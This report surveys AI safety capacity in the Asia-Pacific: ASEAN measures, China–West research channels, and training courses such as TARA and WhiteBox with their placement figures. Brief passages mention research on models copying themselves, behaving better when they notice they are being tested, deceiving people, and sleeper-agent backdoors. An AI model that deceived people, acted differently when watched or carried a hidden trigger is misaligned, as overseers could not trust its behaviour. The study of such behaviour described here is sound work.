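ASEAN can reach every government in the region, but it has so far relied almost entirely on voluntary measures. The first, in February 2024, was the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, calls it a baseline standard in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025). A ministry with no AI specialists can use the guide as a starting point, but ASEAN does not penalize companies that ignore it.

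| Measure | Date | Legally binding | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | No | Available as a reference |
| Expanded guide for generative AI, and a roadmap for responsible AI | January 2025 | No | Roadmap runs to 2030 |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) | Declaration in October 2025 | No | Formal start promised by the end of 2026 |
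| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed in November 2026 | Yes | AI programmes still to be negotiated |
| Declaration on AI for small businesses | November 2026 | No | Adopted |

The safety network is the most relevant of these for research capacity. ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration on the network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its functions include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping governments develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025). CADE, a project that helps civil society take part in digital policy, also notes that the declaration names civil society as a partner. This gives groups such as SAIPH a reason to ask to take part, but does not entitle them to do so.

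Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network and will host it. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) describes a planned permanent secretariat, and its location in Kuala Lumpur was confirmed after the digital ministers' meeting in January 2026 (Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026)). In July, Kao said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) that the network was still due to be formally established later that year. The Manila summit in November produced several AI agreements, but HeadTopics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*, a digest of press reports, does not mention the network's opening.

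The budget is also unsettled. The declaration left ministers to work out how to fund the network, Malaysia gave no figure when it welcomed the declaration, and Kao gave none in July. Without money for staff, the secretariat could organise meetings and circulate documents but could not test models. ASEAN's main secretariat runs on equal contributions from its members, which tends to limit its budget to what the poorest can afford. The network could do more if Malaysia, Singapore or an outside partner paid a larger share. Japan is one candidate. Its prime minister announced an AI safety and security partnership with ASEAN on 17 November, but the announcement did not include a sum for the network.

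The digital economy agreement is binding, but this doesn't mean ASEAN now has binding AI safety rules. In SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026), Philippine trade undersecretary Allan Gepty says that AI agreements among members usually concern economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers. Members will negotiate the programmes after the agreement takes effect. The declaration on small businesses encourages voluntary AI governance, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*.

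### National efforts in Malaysia and Vietnam

Malaysia is also building capacity. In July 2026, the government launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a state body that coordinates AI policy, and announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute to assess systems, red-team them and develop talent. *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, reports that AI Malaysia also has the role of a national AI security institute, so it is unclear how the two bodies will divide the work. If the safety institute hires competent testers, the ASEAN network's secretariat in the same city could draw on them.

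The government is also preparing an AI governance bill and expects to bring it to parliament in early 2027. The Egyptian news site El Balad, relaying a Bernama report, describes rules that depend on how much harm a system could do as well as on the industry that uses it. The safety institute's planned responsibilities include risk assessments and a way to report incidents, but it has yet to show what it can test.

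Vietnam has gone further with legislation. It has passed an AI law and issued a decree on how to apply it, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026). At a meeting of Chinese and ASEAN officials in September, deputy science minister Hoang Minh called for joint research and shared methods of assessing risk. He also wanted tests to account for each country's language and culture, as Singapore's red-teaming challenges have begun to do on a small scale.

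## Links with researchers in mainland China and Hong Kong

A company in Manila or Hanoi that adapts an open-weight model has a good chance of using a Chinese one. Worldwide, about 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, are based on Chinese models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The people best placed to make those Chinese models safer mostly work in mainland China, which also produces more AI safety research than anywhere else in the region.

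### The research base on the mainland

Universities and state-backed laboratories do most of this research. Tsinghua University in Beijing is one of the top producers, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and created SALAD-Bench, a safety test set (IAPS, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*). The laboratory also develops its own models, so its safety programme competes with other work for money and computing power.

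About one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety comes from that laboratory, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. Concordia's report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months and traced a substantial share of them to 11 research groups. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60 a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast by Nathan Labenz, who had spent two weeks in the country that July.

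Concordia counts only work it considers relevant to frontier AI, such as studies of machine unlearning or power-seeking models. Under the Emerging Technology Observatory's much broader definition, China averaged about 94 articles a month from 2019 to 2024. Because the totals depend so heavily on the definition, the three- to fourfold rise in Concordia's count is more informative, although Concordia may also have become better at finding papers. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month. That range is too wide to show whether China is level with them or far behind.

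Much of the Chinese work resembles Western work. Chinese groups have studied whether models can copy themselves and whether they behave better when they notice they are being tested. At an event around the 2026 Shanghai AI conference, Labenz saw a talk on confining a model's hazardous abilities to particular parts of it so that an operator could switch those parts off. AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a similar method the same month. If the two teams worked independently, as Labenz believes, each could probably have saved the other some time.

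Foreign researchers may still struggle to find their counterparts. China has almost no independent nonprofits working on AI safety, and ChinaTalk describes the subject as more of a hobby there than a career, outside a few doctoral and state-backed positions. A Berkeley nonprofit seeking a Chinese partner will usually deal with a professor, whose university has its own rules about foreign projects.

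### CnAISDA and Concordia AI

China's counterpart to the state institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which started in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association's main function was to represent China in talks abroad, and saw few signs that it would test models itself.

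CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large ministry think tank. At least one relevant group is missing, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* points out that the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance is not on the list.

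This arrangement gives a foreign institute a point of contact, but anyone who wants to run a joint test has to approach a member that does testing, such as CAICT. Singer and colleagues consider the network's claim to government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government, so a foreign official can't assume that a proposal from one of the network's experts is also the government's.

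Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a national working group on AI safety standards. At its first meeting, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating tests, but it would be hard to achieve. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes got very different results even in their joint test of data leaks.

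Concordia AI does much of the work of explaining the two research communities to each other. Kwan Yee Ng, one of its staff, described it as a social enterprise in *AI Policy in China*, a talk at a FAR.AI event (Ng, 2024). It publishes English briefings on Chinese research and policy, and its risk monitor compares the abilities and safety of 47 frontier models in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia publishes the monitor openly in Chinese and English, and Chinese models generally do worse on it than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. So a group in Beijing can evidently publish some findings unflattering to Chinese companies.

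Concordia has an interest in showing that Chinese safety research is growing, and outsiders who don't read Chinese have few other sources for checking its counts. If it closed or the authorities stopped tolerating it, several of the channels described below would weaken at the same time.

### How the channels work

The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023 and bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days to agree on a public statement. From 22 to 25 July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others met in Shanghai, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as local partner. They warned that AI systems might deceive people and called for international cooperation to keep advanced systems under human control, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks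 from AI*.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 and influenced several arms control treaties, but it could do so only because governments were negotiating. IDAIS has produced statements but no treaty or binding commitment, and for most of its existence Washington and Beijing have barely discussed AI safety.

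The Safe AI Forum has also contributed to research. Saad Siddiqui, who is listed with the Forum in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), was one of the lead writers of a paper on areas where rivals could cooperate. Both editions of the Consensus rely on that paper. The contribution is modest, but easier to trace than the effect of a statement.

Joint writing is another channel. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reported that prominent Chinese and Western scientists published a joint article on frontier risks in autumn 2023. Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Chinese scientists helped draft the Singapore Consensus. These documents review evidence or recommend policies. A joint experiment requires much more from both sides, including shared code, access to the same models and months of regular contact, and none of the channels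 is yet known for producing one.

The World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July, reaches far more people. In 2025 CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In 2026 President Xi Jinping gave the keynote, and speakers at Concordia's forum included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. SASH's verification device was reportedly on show there too.

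ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian security think tank, calls the conference a shopfront where China shows foreigners its products and its ideas about governance. That description fits the main stage better than the side events, where researchers can talk without an audience of ministers. Most of the working relationships probably come from the side events, though nobody has counted them. The governance action plan from the 2025 conference contained detailed safety proposals but no clear route to implementing them.

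Mentoring offers longer contact than a conference does. SASH's fellowship, for example, has Chinese and Western mentors, though it has no finished projects yet. A newer hub, which opened in July at Tsinghua's College of AI, aims to send Chinese students abroad and bring foreign residents to Beijing. Labenz attended the launch, where speakers named Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models and mentioned SASH. The hub's founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing. The hub has no track record yet, but it will be close to far more Chinese researchers than a hub in Singapore can be.

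### AI Safety Hong Kong

AI Safety Hong Kong (AISHK) is a volunteer group that wants to build a permanent hub connecting the Chinese and Western AI industries. In a funding application on the grant-making site Manifund, AISHK argues that Hong Kong is the best place to influence the Chinese industry as a whole. Chinese AI companies incorporate, raise capital and launch products for foreign markets there. The city also has its own legal system, and its government wants it to be a "superconnector" between the mainland and the world.

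This is a good argument for influence through finance. A founder trying to sell shares may listen to an investor who asks how the company tests its models. AISHK plans to study AI in Hong Kong's financial sector, and one of its leaders works on risk technology in banking. But the people who raise capital in Hong Kong are mostly executives, bankers and lawyers. AISHK accepts that more of the leading laboratories and technical talent are in Beijing, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Shanghai, so those cities are probably a better starting point for anyone who mainly wants to work with researchers.

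Shenzhen is a partial exception because it borders Hong Kong. AISHK says a growing number of people cross the border for its events, but does not say how many.

The group's first six months, without outside funding, produced:

- monthly webinars with an average live audience of more than 50
- monthly reading groups of 20 to 25 people
- more than 400 newsletter subscribers
- a student group in development at the Chinese University of Hong Kong

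This is a respectable start for people with full-time jobs. The webinar audience is global, so the reading groups are a better measure of local interest. They get about 40 registrations for 25 to 30 places. AISHK hopes to expand them to more than 40 people and to run a five-week introductory course with Chinese and regional readings.

AISHK is candid about its worries that it will remain a small English-speaking circle, that the people it trains will take jobs abroad, and that large audiences will come because of the word "AI" and never work on safety. It reports that a decent rate of people become interested in safety but gives no figure, and becoming interested falls well short of doing a research project. A useful test would be to ask this year's regular attendees, a year from now, what work they have done.

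Language seems to be the most serious problem for a group that wants to reach the mainland. AISHK would translate its materials into Chinese only if it received more than the minimum funding it requested. Its confirmed outside webinar speakers come from Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute (an American nonprofit), Oxford, and universities in Hong Kong. None are from a mainland institution. People leaving would do less damage, since a Mandarin-speaking graduate who joins a safety team in London could become a useful contact for researchers in both places.

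### Is there really "almost no connection"?

AISHK's claim to funders that the global AI safety movement has "almost no connection" to Chinese researchers, laboratories and governance institutions is wrong if taken literally. Chinese scientists helped plan the Singapore exchanges, and staff of large Chinese companies joined the second. IDAIS has been meeting since 2023, and foreign scientists speak in Shanghai every summer.

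The same few people appear in several of the channels, so a few retirements could weaken more than one at once. Xue Lan helped draft the first Consensus, is a leading figure in CnAISDA and spoke at Concordia's forum, while Andrew Yao is prominent in both CnAISDA and IDAIS. Doctoral students and company engineers, who do most of the experiments, have far fewer chances to meet their foreign counterparts. DeepSeek was absent from both Singapore exchanges.

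Chinese organisations also seem to follow American AI safety debates more than Western researchers follow Chinese work. Labenz learned of a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to compile a daily report on American safety debates, yet he could find no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch. His conversations were held under a rule against naming anyone, so readers can't check the story about the company. The lack of coverage is easier to check, and it suggests that Western researchers could learn a lot just by reading what Chinese groups publish.

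AISHK acknowledges the work of Concordia and the Safe AI Forum but complains that very little field-building happens inside the Chinese industry. The complaint seems fair, although the Tsinghua hub is now trying to build the field inside Chinese universities.

### The case for and against neutral meeting places

An American company that hesitates to send staff to Beijing may agree to send them to Singapore. Neither side has to visit the other's capital, and Singapore has no frontier AI developer of its own, so its hosts have less to gain from what they overhear. Travel is also simpler for Chinese participants, who can visit Singapore without a visa for up to 30 days. That is long enough for a conference but not for an eleven-week fellowship, so a hub has to arrange immigration papers for Chinese fellows.

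Meetings on neutral ground favour people who have travel money, good English and permission from their employers, and these people are usually senior. A foreign researcher who spends a month at Tsinghua can meet dozens of students who will never attend a meeting in Singapore. Mainland residents also need a permit to enter Hong Kong, although the trip from Shenzhen is short.

Neither Hong Kong nor Singapore is an entirely neutral meeting place. Hong Kong is part of China, and its security laws apply to visitors. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund holds a stake in Anthropic, a company that many Chinese researchers distrust. China is also creating its own venues. DigiChina's *Forum* covers the establishment of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. The new organization gives Beijing another reason to prefer meetings at home.

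Singapore is probably the best choice for work on verification, because both governments would have to trust the place where inspectors test the equipment. For ordinary joint research, being near the researchers matters more than neutrality.

### Secrecy, export controls and the fear of helping a rival

AI Safety Hong Kong deals with national security law in one sentence, stating that none of its activities break it. This is plausible for public reading groups and submissions to official consultations. A research hub would face harder questions, because Hong Kong's security laws cover state secrets and some dealings with foreign organisations. If a mainland engineer described an unpublished flaw in a company's model at a private workshop, the organisers might need legal advice on what they could do with the information.

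Mainland rules already restrict what researchers can share. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, used to keep a public list of software flaws that its model had found. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the company has since removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases. China also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. On a podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer suggests that after a major AI incident Beijing would close itself off rather than share what happened. Contacts between researchers could therefore fail when other countries most needed them.

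Export controls cause practical and political trouble. American chip restrictions limit the experiments that Chinese groups can run, and Washington's order against giving foreigners access to Anthropic's strongest models would also exclude Chinese partners from work on those models. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, recalls that anger over export controls was one reason Beijing at first resisted discussing AI safety with the Biden administration (ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*). *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls as still the main Chinese grievance at the 2026 Shanghai conference. China has since introduced AI export controls of its own, though Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end the release of open-weight models (*AI Safety in China*).

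Some funders avoid work connected with China because of the politics. Others are becoming more interested, and Coefficient Giving has advertised for grant-makers with a background in China. But even willing foreign donors face a 2016 Chinese law that requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved partner, under police oversight.

Much of this caution comes from the worry that shared research will strengthen a rival. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats China's advanced AI as a threat to American national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead allows. On that view, anything that helps Chinese developers catch up also reduces the time available for safety work. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how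 large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Without a clear answer, the argument can justify refusing almost any cooperation.

The worry is much weaker for published safety research than for unpublished methods, because Chinese groups already read and build on published work, and refusing to meet them wouldn't change that. Western researchers know much less about Chinese work than Chinese researchers know about theirs, so they may well have more to gain from closer contact.

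Mistrust on the Chinese side may be just as hard to overcome. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as dangerous as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found that online reactions in China were overwhelmingly supportive. People who comment on a viral post are a poor sample of Chinese researchers, but some who agreed with Liu may be engineers whom Western groups hope to meet.

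The two countries also tend to have different concerns about AI. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about social and political stability than about AI as a threat to human survival, though he sees some overlap on cyberattacks and runaway systems. A first joint experiment would probably be easiest on one of those two subjects, using open-weight models that both teams can lawfully download.

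## Training courses and what becomes of their graduates

Joint experiments need trained people, and the best-known training courses are far from Asia. ARENA, a programming course for future AI safety engineers, runs full-time and in person in London for four to five weeks. Its ninth round was scheduled for October and November 2026. MATS, the American mentoring programme, is harder to enter. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and a cohort has about 120 places, or one for every 18 applicants.

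A software engineer in Brisbane with a mortgage and two young children can't easily spend five weeks in London. An engineer in Manila may also need a visa and several months' pay to make the trip. Introductory courses such as BlueDot Impact's are easy to take from anywhere, but they consist mainly of discussion and don't teach participants to build experiments. Several courses in the Asia-Pacific now try to offer practical training closer to home.

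### How TARA works

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) has spread furthest. Its founder, Yanni Kyriacos, proposed it in 2024 while running AI Safety Australia & New Zealand. He estimated that flying people to a residential camp and housing them would multiply the budget by five to ten, so TARA participants meet on Saturdays in their own city and the teacher joins online. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who also advises SASH's fellowship, paid for the whole pilot, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025.

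TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline by Meeting People Where They Are* (2025) describes how the pilot worked:

1. **Selection.** TARA chose 21 of 46 applicants from their written applications, without interviews.
2. **Deposit.** Each participant paid A$150 and got A$165 back after attending at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completing a project.
3. **Saturday sessions.** From 9.30 to 5, participants heard an hour's lecture and then programmed in pairs, with a new partner each week. One remote teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, supported both cities.
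4. **Home study.** Participants spent almost three and a half hours a week on the material outside the sessions.
5. **Project.** In the last three weeks, they did a small piece of research and presented it.

The exercises came from the ARENA curriculum. Three weeks covered the basics of neural networks, five covered transformers (the design behind modern language models) and interpretability, and another three covered evaluations. In the hardest week, participants studied OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers use it to investigate whether a model keeps track of the board internally.

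TARA covered roughly one day of ARENA material a week. The full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so the pilot left out reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Several participants wished it had been covered, and TARA's description of the 2026 course includes it.

Some projects were useful exercises, such as adding a published benchmark to a shared collection of tests. Others were closer to new research. One participant used linear probes (simple detectors trained on a model's internal signals) to try to remove knowledge of bioweapons from a language model, and was turning the project into a paper.

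Remote teaching lets a city start a course before it has an expert of its own. Kidd noted in 2024 that Kyriacos had not yet found a good teacher for all of Australia, so finding one for every city would have been much harder. When the course ends, however, the city has a dozen or so new graduates and still no experienced researcher to supervise them. TARA admits that it gave its first cohort too little support after the course.

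### From two cities to twelve

For its first round of 2026, TARA aimed to add Brisbane, Singapore, Manila, Taipei and Tokyo to the original two cities. Shortly before the start, it had accepted about 75 people in six cities and had nine places left, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick Takes*, the founder's notes on the EA Forum. Taipei was not among the six, presumably because it had too few strong applicants. If TARA filled the nine places, the round was four times the size of the pilot.

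TARA listed twelve target cities for its second round of 2026, including Taipei again, Hong Kong, Auckland and three in India. It said that demand and the strength of applicants would decide which of them went ahead. It offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, which comes to about A$14,560 over 14 weeks. If each teacher has 26 students, the number TARA planned for earlier in the year, that is about A$560 a student.

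TARA believes it could eventually train more than 1,000 people a year, and its teaching might well scale that far. The next step for graduates is harder to expand because it needs far more staff per person. A TARA class has one teacher for 26 people, while MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. Another thousand good applicants would raise the standard of MATS's intake but would not add any places.

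### What the 60% figure means

Nineteen of the 21 people in the pilot finished, a completion rate of 90%. A year later, TARA reported that 60% of its surveyed 2025 graduates had obtained a fellowship or an AI safety role, or 9 of the 15 it had tracked. Both figures concern the same cohort, because the pilot was TARA's only course in 2025. The placement rate depends on what happened to the people TARA did not track:

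| Assumption | Placed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the four untracked graduates | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| All four found something | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| None of the four found anything | 9 of 19 | 47% |
| None of the four did, nor the two who dropped out | 9 of 21 | 43% |

People with good news may be more likely to answer a survey, so the true figure is probably below 60%. The sample is also so small that, even if it fairly represented everyone TARA might teach, 9 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a long-run rate from about 36% to 80%.

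Kyriacos had set a target of more than half the cohort in AI safety roles within 12 months. The 60% figure is above that target, but it includes fellowships, which usually last a few months and may not lead to further work. At six months, TARA had reported that 29% were in roles and 29% had won competitive fellowships, without saying how many people each percentage represented or whether anyone was in both groups. It had also reported two published projects.

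Its figures for graduates' motivation are also inconsistent. In the original report, 15 of the 19 graduates (79%) were more motivated to work in AI safety than before. The announcement for 2026 gives 89% for the same cohort. The second number may come from a different survey, but prospective donors have reason to ask why the two differ.

None of this shows how many of the nine would have found a place without the course. People who give up 14 Saturdays to study AI safety are unusually keen, and the cohort included software engineers and academic machine-learning researchers. ARENA has the same problem. According to its impact report, most of the spring 2025 participants with job offers already had them when they arrived, and came to prepare for the work.

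On average, TARA's graduates gave themselves a 41.8% chance of completing the ARENA curriculum on their own, which implies that about 8 of the 19 would have done so and that the other 11 finished because of the course. These guesses are some evidence of the course's effect, but the graduates made them just after a course they had enjoyed, and they were estimating their chances of finishing exercises, not of getting a job.

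A comparison group would provide much better evidence. TARA turned away 25 people in 2025 and could ask them what they are doing now. They were probably weaker on average than the people it admitted, so a fairer comparison would be to admit borderline applicants by lottery and follow both those who got in and those who didn't. TARA would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the placement rate from 40% to 60%, which would take several rounds even at its present size.

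### What the course cost

The pilot's direct cost was A$18,880, or A$899 for each of the 21 entrants. TARA later clarified that this excludes pay for the organisers, because they either volunteered or lived on other grants. Both venues were free. Each additional student would have cost about A$380, so about A$10,900 of the total was fixed. Larger classes would therefore cost less per person until TARA had to hire another teacher.

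Paying an organiser with a full-time salary of A$80,000 to work half-time on the pilot for six months would have added A$20,000 and brought the cost to about A$1,850 a student.

The course still looks cheap at that price. Even if eight of the nine placed graduates would have succeeded anyway, the pilot would have cost about A$39,000 for one additional person in the field, less than five months' salary for an engineer on A$100,000. Uncertainty about the course's effect is therefore a poor reason not to fund it, unless the effect is close to zero. But that uncertainty does mean that 60% may not be the proportion of students whose careers TARA changed.

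### WhiteBox Research in Manila

WhiteBox Research took younger people, taught a narrower subject and spent far more per person. Its founders wanted to build an AI safety community in Southeast Asia and chose Manila for its low rents, widespread English and relaxed visa rules. They focused on interpretability because beginners can run small experiments and quickly see whether an idea works.

In 2024, WhiteBox had 53 applicants for its first fellowship and accepted 13, with an average age of 21. The selection was more demanding than TARA's. Applicants solved visual puzzles, wrote about AI safety papers, attempted programming problems that were difficult for GPT-4, and then had an interview. One of those accepted had won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics.

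The fellowship took 10 to 15 hours a week for five months. WhiteBox Research (2024) reports that 10 of the 13 fellows went on to three months of supervised research after more than two months of training. Fellows had to succeed in the training to continue, so the other three may not have dropped out. Six of the ten worked alone on open problems in interpretability, two joined a project on AI and cyberattacks, and two studied sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a hidden trigger sets them off.

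Four fellows came third in an AI security hackathon with a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions. A fifth was on a winning team at another hackathon, with a member of WhiteBox's staff. Apart Research, which organised both events, invited all five to join its longer research programme.

WhiteBox also published forecasts, which few training programmes do. Its three staff members estimated a 52% chance that at least one fellow would win a substantial research fellowship, job or grant by the end of 2024, and raised it to 75% after Apart's invitations. They gave themselves a 54% chance of solving or making real progress on four open problems by September. Outsiders can check these forecasts later, which is harder to do with a phrase as vague as "promising results".

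Brian Tan, a co-founder of WhiteBox, told donors that it had received US$93,200 for a second cohort and had started it. His public updates do not include placement numbers for the first cohort or show whether WhiteBox was still teaching in 2026. One co-founder had already left because of ill health, a serious loss for a team of three or four people.

WhiteBox's first cohort had at least US$72,490 in funding, or almost US$5,600 for each of the 13 fellows, compared with about US$590 in direct costs for each TARA student. Most of the difference probably comes from salaries, because WhiteBox paid its staff and TARA's figure excludes its organisers. The figures are therefore of little use for judging which course is more efficient.

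### Tokyo and Singapore

Volunteers in Tokyo have also taught the ARENA curriculum. Koskinen's *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan* mentions this alongside about 80 AI safety events in a year, and says that relying on volunteers constantly strains the groups, most of which have to pass up promising opportunities for lack of time. In *AI Safety in Japan Has Deeper Problems Than Capital*, Ajay writes that he teaches the curriculum to more than 20 students in Tokyo and now also to students in Taipei and Hong Kong. Taipei and Hong Kong are on TARA's latest list and Tokyo was in its previous round, so this is probably TARA's own course, in which case adding his students to TARA's would count them twice.

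ML4Good, which runs short residential camps mostly in Europe and Latin America, held one in Singapore from 20 to 28 September 2025. Valerie Pang of SASH coordinated the camp. The 14 participants came from Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Taiwan, China and Japan. A typical day ran from 9 am to 7.30 pm, with lectures, programming, discussions and career planning. The camp ended with a ten-hour project.

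Ten hours is enough to try out an idea but not to do research that others can build on. The camp's main effect may be on people's plans. In *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, one participant describes arriving unsure about working on AI safety and leaving ready to spend more time on it, partly because the other people were welcoming. The participant had also assumed the field required an advanced degree, but learned that it didn't.

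That participant believed the camp was ML4Good's first in Asia. The spring 2026 round had sites in Europe, Canada and South Africa but none in Asia, though ML4Good said it expected to add an East Asian date for the summer. TARA's Singapore course began less than six months after the Singapore camp and was a natural next step for people who had become interested there and could already program.

Jonathan Ng also planned a version of ARENA for Singapore, which may or may not have run. His 2025 proposal, *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)*, described a four-week full-time camp at SASH for 12 people that June, costing about US$15,300. The Singapore AISI was already paying the project director's salary. Kidd noticed that parts of the text came from TARA's proposal without credit, and Ng apologised and renamed the camp RECAP. The episode was embarrassing, but copying a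 successful course is a sensible way to spread it, and TARA openly invites others to do so.

In the discussion of that proposal, Chris Leong, who advises AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, argued that every course of this kind would attract people who want free machine learning training but don't care about safety. An intensive programming course leaves little time to change their minds, so Leong wanted organisers to select for motivation as well as ability, but warned that publishing the criteria would help applicants fake their motivation.

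### Mentors and drop-outs

The most candid account of what goes wrong comes from outside AI safety. SEACrowd, a volunteer community that develops AI for Southeast Asian languages, ran an online apprenticeship in 2024–25 in which experienced researchers guided beginners through a whole research project. Samuel Cahyawijaya (2025), a lead mentor, describes three teams, with 11 apprentices in total, that produced two workshop papers and a set of dialogues in Southeast Asian languages. He doesn't say how many people started or left, so the 11 may not include those who dropped out.

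The difficulties he describes made one another worse. Apprentices had jobs and studies, and their free time varied. When one or two members of a team knew much more than the others, they did most of the technical work and burned out, while the rest felt they were slowing the team down and lost interest. The mentors were volunteers too. Some became busy and left a team waiting, and teams with several mentors could get conflicting advice.

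The apprenticeship also had no fixed end, since each team was supposed to continue until its paper was ready. Teams started enthusiastically but lost momentum when early experiments failed. For 2026, SEACrowd set a four-month limit with a presentation halfway through. It also planned to match the teams' skills more carefully and to arrange cover for overloaded mentors.

TARA had some of the same trouble. Its weekly change of partners sometimes put a strong programmer with a much weaker one, and participants said the mismatch slowed them down. But TARA had a paid teacher, a timetable and a refundable deposit from the start, and it mostly used exercises with known answers, all of which make a course easier to finish. Original research is more discouraging because nobody knows whether a project will work, so TARA's 90% completion rate doesn't mean that 90% of its students could finish a SEACrowd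 project.

WhiteBox's experience shows that beginners can manage with little mentor time, but that even this is hard to find. It asked outside mentors for about 45 minutes a week by video with one or two fellows, or roughly ten hours over 13 weeks. When Renan Araujo gave WhiteBox its first US$12,000 in 2023, he expected finding experienced mentors to be its main challenge. WhiteBox eventually found three for the research phase, including Clement Neo, who later founded Neo Research in Singapore.

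### Who stays, who moves and who leaves the field

Neither TARA's nor WhiteBox's figures show where their graduates live. The best evidence is a few individual careers, which organisers tend to mention because they went well.

Zac Broeren studied the internals of a chess model in the TARA pilot, and by 2026 he was managing the programme while taking a master's degree in Sydney. Nelson Gardner-Challis, who helped organise the pilot, went on to LASR Labs, a research programme in London, and became technical lead at Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. In Singapore, the proposal for RECAP listed Apollo Research, the British institute and the United States Congress among the destinations of its technical director's former students. These placements suggest that a teacher in Singapore could prepare people for good jobs, though most of the jobs listed were abroad.

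Kidd points out that Australians can get British and American work visas relatively easily. He counted about 12 Australians among MATS's fellows by late 2024, around 4% of the total. Filipino or Indonesian graduates of equal ability will often find it harder to move to Britain or the United States.

People who leave the field are the hardest to identify. Six of TARA's 15 tracked graduates had neither a role nor a fellowship after a year, but some may still have been applying, and others may have been happy to keep their old jobs and do safety research at weekends. In Tokyo, Koskinen saw people give up for lack of funding. Some of them had already trained elsewhere, so another course would probably not have kept them in the field.

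A graduate may also use the training to make AI more powerful. Kidd raised this risk when he funded TARA, since the same skills are valuable to any AI developer. WhiteBox said it would not support fellows who wanted jobs doing that work. It can withhold a reference or a desk, but it can't stop anyone from applying. Course organisers who count every job at an AI company as a success will miss the problem.

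### Emigration as a loss and as a gain

The region's main loss from emigration comes later, when the emigrants are not there to train others. Suppose a Manila course produces four good researchers a year, each able to supervise two newcomers after three years' experience. Each class eventually adds eight supervised places if all four stay, but only two if three leave. Newcomers without a local supervisor must keep asking busy people they don't know in other time zones for 45 minutes a week. Local regulators and state institutes also lose people they might have hired. One of Kyriacos's arguments for TARA was that an Australian safety institute would need technical staff.

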